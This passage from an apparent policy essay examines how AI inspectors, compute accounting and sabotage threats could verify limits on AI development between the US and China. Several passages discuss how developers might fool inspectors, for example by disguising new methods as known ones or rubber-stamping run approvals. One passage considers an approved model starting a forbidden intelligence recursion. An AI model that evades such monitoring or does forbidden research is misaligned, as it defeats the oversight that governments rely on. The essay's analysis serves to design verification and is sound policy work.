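Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach $10^{22}$ operations and two years to reach $10^{24}$, so clusters small enough to escape monitoring could not easily break the main rule. But large sites would need very accurate accounting. The 4 million missing chip-hours in the earlier example are enough for almost six forbidden runs a month, and to rule out even one, inspectors would have to confirm more than 99% of the datacenter's hours. An AI inspector could help interpret the records, but most of this work is measuring and finding hardware.

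Checking other rules requires judgement about research. A training run that requires approval may use only methods on an official whitelist, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must each check the code and approve it in writing. They may not take any data away, but they would remember what they read, so this is an obvious job for an AI inspector. Comparing code with a list of known methods also resembles the factual questions that Rowstron's auditor answered well, although a cheating developer would try to disguise a new method as a known one.

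The draft also restricts research, because a single discovery could undermine the limits on computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists restricted areas including more efficient AI chips, training spread over many sites, and methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance". Deciding whether an idea belongs in the last group requires predicting what it will lead to, and experts can honestly disagree about that.

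An AI inspector would miss much of this research because a scientist can test an idea in a run too small to need approval or work it out on paper. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies instead. Scher and colleagues think this approach is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

That reasoning weakens once AIs can do the research. Scher and colleagues designed their rules mainly to stop training, and the draft lets people keep using existing models. An approved model running on declared chips could therefore start a recursion by doing forbidden work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if an existing model could automate much of AI development, states would also have to control what people use it for, which would require more intrusive checks. The companies' use of AI in research suggests that this problem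 is close.

Cankaya considers this the hardest kind of violation to catch and expects that counting operations will not be enough, because the total could look the same whether the model was answering customers or designing its successor. Someone would have to read samples of what the model wrote and decide what the work was for. There would be millions of jobs a day, many containing private data. People could not read enough of them, and neither government would want the other's staff to try. An AI inspector would be most useful here, but it would need the taps and the accounting to ensure that the samples were genuine and complete.

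## Would AI inspections make deterrence more stable?

If the taps, the audit rooms and the AI inspector all worked, two governments would receive regular verdicts about each other's datacenters and could still disable those datacenters. Critics of MAIM doubt that this would calm either government, and one doubts that the inspections could even begin.

### Can a threat win inspections?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to make a rival open its datacenters. David Abecassis of MIRI, in *Refining MAIM*, calls this circular. A threat works only if the state making it can tell when its rival has crossed the red line, but here the state needs inspections to tell, and it hopes to get them by making the threat. The one way out Abecassis sees is to threaten other things, such as harmless datacenters or targets outside AI, until the rival lets inspectors in. That would be blackmail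 with no obvious precedent, and whatever the rival then revealed would need very careful checking.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not address this argument directly, but they argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. In Hendrycks and Khoja's account, states begin with a vague threat and whatever their spies can find, then clarify the limits through talks. This breaks the circle because states can start with espionage. A government with satellite pictures of a new datacenter and an informant inside it can start asking questions without an inspector's findings.

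The cyberattack comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because everyone would notice if the power grid went down, while an intelligence recursion might run for weeks with no outward sign. The first demands for inspection would also come when the evidence was poorest, which is when a state is most likely to attack a harmless site by mistake. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same American policy. If a damaging cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, China would risk nuclear war by hacking an American AI project, and Washington may not believe that China would dare.

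### Can inspections keep up with the research?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud service. The United States sabotages the project, and China retaliates. An AI inspector is well suited to preventing this mistake because it would read what the chips were running. It would also help with Arnold's complaint that chips and buildings are poor guides to progress. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that owed much of its low cost to better algorithms.

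Arnold's points about timing are harder to answer. The verification tools did not exist when Arnold wrote, and they might not arrive until after AI had passed the dangerous thresholds. A breakthrough could also come too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence.

If they are right, a good inspector would have time to detect the project. An inspector that catches 95% of violations would almost certainly raise an alarm within two weekly visits. If the rival found a disguise that cut detection to 20%, there would be a 17% chance that eight weekly inspections in a row missed the project, and a higher chance if a disguise that worked once tended to work again. After an alarm, governments would also need time to check it and decide what to do. If a recursion took only days, weekly inspections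 could come too late even if they never missed a violation.

Kokotajlo's forecast supports Arnold's worry about preparation. It gives a 50% chance that research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. That would leave about two years to prepare a datacenter that both sides trust, which could take up to six.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but thought it less clear how much this would speed up AI development. Designing an inspection system only for a slow recursion would therefore be a large gamble.

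### Progress without a clear line

Research that AI merely assists doesn't count as a recursion, and Abecassis expects states to approach the line by "salami slicing", in steps too small to justify an attack. AI coding has developed in much the same way. Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) describes how, in four years, AI went from barely writing one coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A rival could not have named a particular day when the companies went too far. A lab where AIs write all the code and plan every experiment would still be permitted as long as a researcher approves each training run, though removing that approval step might take an afternoon.

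Hendrycks and Khoja point out that laws constrain people even when they use loose terms such as "reasonable", but courts settle disputes about what is reasonable. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that early acts of sabotage may have to show where the line is if talks fail.

An AI inspector could help here by measuring how far automation has gone. The two sides might agree to track the share of training runs that start without human approval. The inspector would report only which of four bands a lab falls into, which takes two bits and would show that a lab was approaching the limit before it got there. The lab could cheat by having someone approve every run without reviewing it, so the inspector would also have to check how long reviewers spent on each run and how often they refused approval.

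Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip-making or large concentrations of computing power. Hendrycks and Khoja also allow for earlier lines. These would be easier to monitor, mostly by counting hardware, but would delay some of the benefits of AI.

### What a verdict tells a state

Suppose a government thinks there is a 2% chance that a datacenter hosts a forbidden project. Its AI inspector catches 95% of forbidden projects and wrongly flags 5% of permitted ones. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how an inspector performs against a determined state.

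Out of 1,000 such datacenters, 20 would host forbidden projects, and the inspector would flag 19 of them. It would also flag 49 of the 980 harmless ones. An alarm would therefore be right 19 times out of 68, or about 28% of the time. In general, if $p$ is the chance before the inspection, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate,

$$P(\text{forbidden}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}.$$

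A second, independent alarm raises the chance of a real violation from 28% to about 88%. But the same model reading the same files would probably make the same mistake twice, so the second check should use different evidence, such as power measurements or interviews with staff.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of a forbidden project after an alarm | After a clean verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
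| 95% | 5% | 28% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 5% | 7.5% | 1.7% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95% | 0.1% |

In the middle row, the rival has learned to disguise its work, so a clean verdict only lowers the chance from 2% to 1.7%. Worse, the inspecting government may not know about the disguise and may still believe the chance is 0.1%.

To make alarms more trustworthy, designers should focus on reducing false alarms. Perfect detection would raise the probability that an alarm is correct from 28% to only 29%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 95%. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a harmless datacenter inspected weekly has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the errors are independent.

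### Would a state attack on an alarm?

With the first set of numbers, a government that attacked after a single alarm would hit a harmless datacenter almost three times out of four. It might attack anyway. Suppose an attack costs $K$ in retaliation and escalation, and stops a forbidden project with probability $s$, which avoids a loss of $L$. Attacking then looks worthwhile if the chance $q$ that the project is forbidden satisfies

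$$q>\frac{K}{sL}.$$

If the government thinks that losing to its rival would be ten times as bad as the consequences of an attack, and that sabotage works half the time, the threshold for attacking is 20%. A single alarm is enough to cross it. If it thinks losing would be 200 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%, and it would want to attack at the original 2% even without an inspection. A clean verdict from a reliable inspector would lower the chance to 0.1%, so the government would no longer want to attack. If it knew the rival could fool the inspector, a clean verdict would lower the chance only to 1.7%, which is still above the threshold.

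So for a very frightened government, the main benefit of inspections is the clean verdicts. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organization RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticize MAIM because they expect rivals to watch each other with near-paranoid intensity and misread what they see, producing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is true, but the danger remains, and reliable inspections would reduce it.

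Inspections would make deterrence more stable only if governments were willing to accept some doubt. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) concludes from nuclear arms control that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. Governments could agree beforehand to respond to an alarm with a second check and then questions, and to rule out sabotage until both are complete. This would give a cheating state extra time, which is tolerable if a recursion takes months but not if it takes days.

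### If sabotage only causes delay

Good information is less useful to a government that can't act on it. Abecassis notes that developers can recover from a corrupted training run by going back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have hit. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotage each other's projects, but both carry on more slowly. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could rebuild its datacenters, move its training elsewhere or put its computers underground. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

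Rehman and colleagues also question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state would lose roughly as much by giving up its AI project as it would if a rival sabotaged it, so it may as well try to build it.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat is useful even against a state that races anyway. The state would have to spend money and effort on protection, leaving less for research. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods might push it towards safer ones, and a refusal to allow any transparency would reveal its intentions. They also doubt that a state would race at all costs if it expected such a response. These are good arguments that delay is useful, but they don't show that the prospect of delay would deter a government that expects the winner to dominate the world. AI inspections can't solve that problem. If sabotage rarely works, $s$ is small and the threshold for attacking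 is high, so a government could be certain that a forbidden project exists and still have no attack worth making.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the deterrence argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, there is a 60% chance that China's attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three happen is about 25%. Delaney thinks that whether such a standoff would last "depends crucially on verification", because without it each side feels pressure to cheat first. On this view, inspections help mainly by keeping the standoff from collapsing and do little to make the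 original threat believable.

### Could inspections help choose targets?

Inspections could also make sabotage more effective. An alarm shows an attacker which building to hit, although a yes-or-no verdict doesn't reveal anything about the building's cooling pipes or network cables. The rest of the verification system exposes much more, because it needs a register of where the chips are and engineers who know the cabling well enough to install taps. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this kind of exposure makes states refuse inspections.

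Even talks can produce useful intelligence. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former officials value AI safety talks partly because the talks would show the United States China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read the same article, and may suspect that the talks are partly meant to gather intelligence.

MAIM's supporters can accept some of this exposure, because they want AI projects to remain vulnerable. A comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, apparently by a co-author of the original paper, suggests that states might agree to disclose how much computing power they have, where it is and what it is doing. Such an agreement could be stable if both sides were equally exposed, but a state with fewer datacenters or weaker hackers would give away more than it received.

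Mazarr proposes the opposite approach. The two countries would promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would make their own harder to attack, partly by hiding and dispersing them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. A country that can survive an attack has less to fear from revealing where its datacenters are. But Mazarr also wants the United States to know as much as possible about China's AI programme, which will be difficult if China hides and disperses its projects too. Strengthening declared datacenters avoids this conflict better than hiding them does, because inspectors can still read the code in a fortified building.

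### Do inspections need the threat of sabotage?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a moratorium on AI development partly because nobody could verify it. That objection would weaken if AI inspectors and the measurements they depend on worked. Hendrycks and Khoja say that wary rivals would refuse a voluntary halt unless they could detect violations and stop them. Inspections would help with detection. Violations would still need a penalty, but the other side could resume its own research or cut off trade instead of attacking a datacenter.

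*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should use trade pressure, through the threat of throttling, to get a deal that binds both countries. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

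Some of the people inspectors would be checking now want such tools. Willison (2026) counts 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies among the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to create ways to pace automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined American legislation that would, among other measures, place evaluators inside the labs. Their work would give the United States practice at checking AI research without exposing it, though China would have little reason to trust American evaluators.

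Wider international efforts are less specific. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies promised outside testing "where appropriate", but neither the United States nor China signed. Later that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

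After a summit in May, China's foreign ministry said the United States and China would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September the two governments formally set up the dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that President Trump was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides would also share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would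 follow an alert.

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes no way to check whether humans are involved. The same week, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said that American labs needed to keep their lead.

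Neither the US nor the Chinese government has announced joint work on verification, but researchers have begun some unofficially. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western authors, draws on past cooperation to examine what the two countries could verify together. Panda proposes an exchange between verification experts, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the official dialogue to prepare verification measures.

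So far, no government has got inspectors into a rival's datacenter, by consent or by coercion. Consent would probably produce better inspections. A government that opens its datacenters under threat has reason to show as little as possible, while one that wants the deal also wants its rivals to believe the inspections that clear it. But a willing government can change its mind if it pulls ahead, and its rivals would then need some way to penalize it for leaving. Sabotage would remain possible under any treaty, because both sides would still have hackers, but the treaty could commit both governments to try other responses to an alarm before resorting to it.
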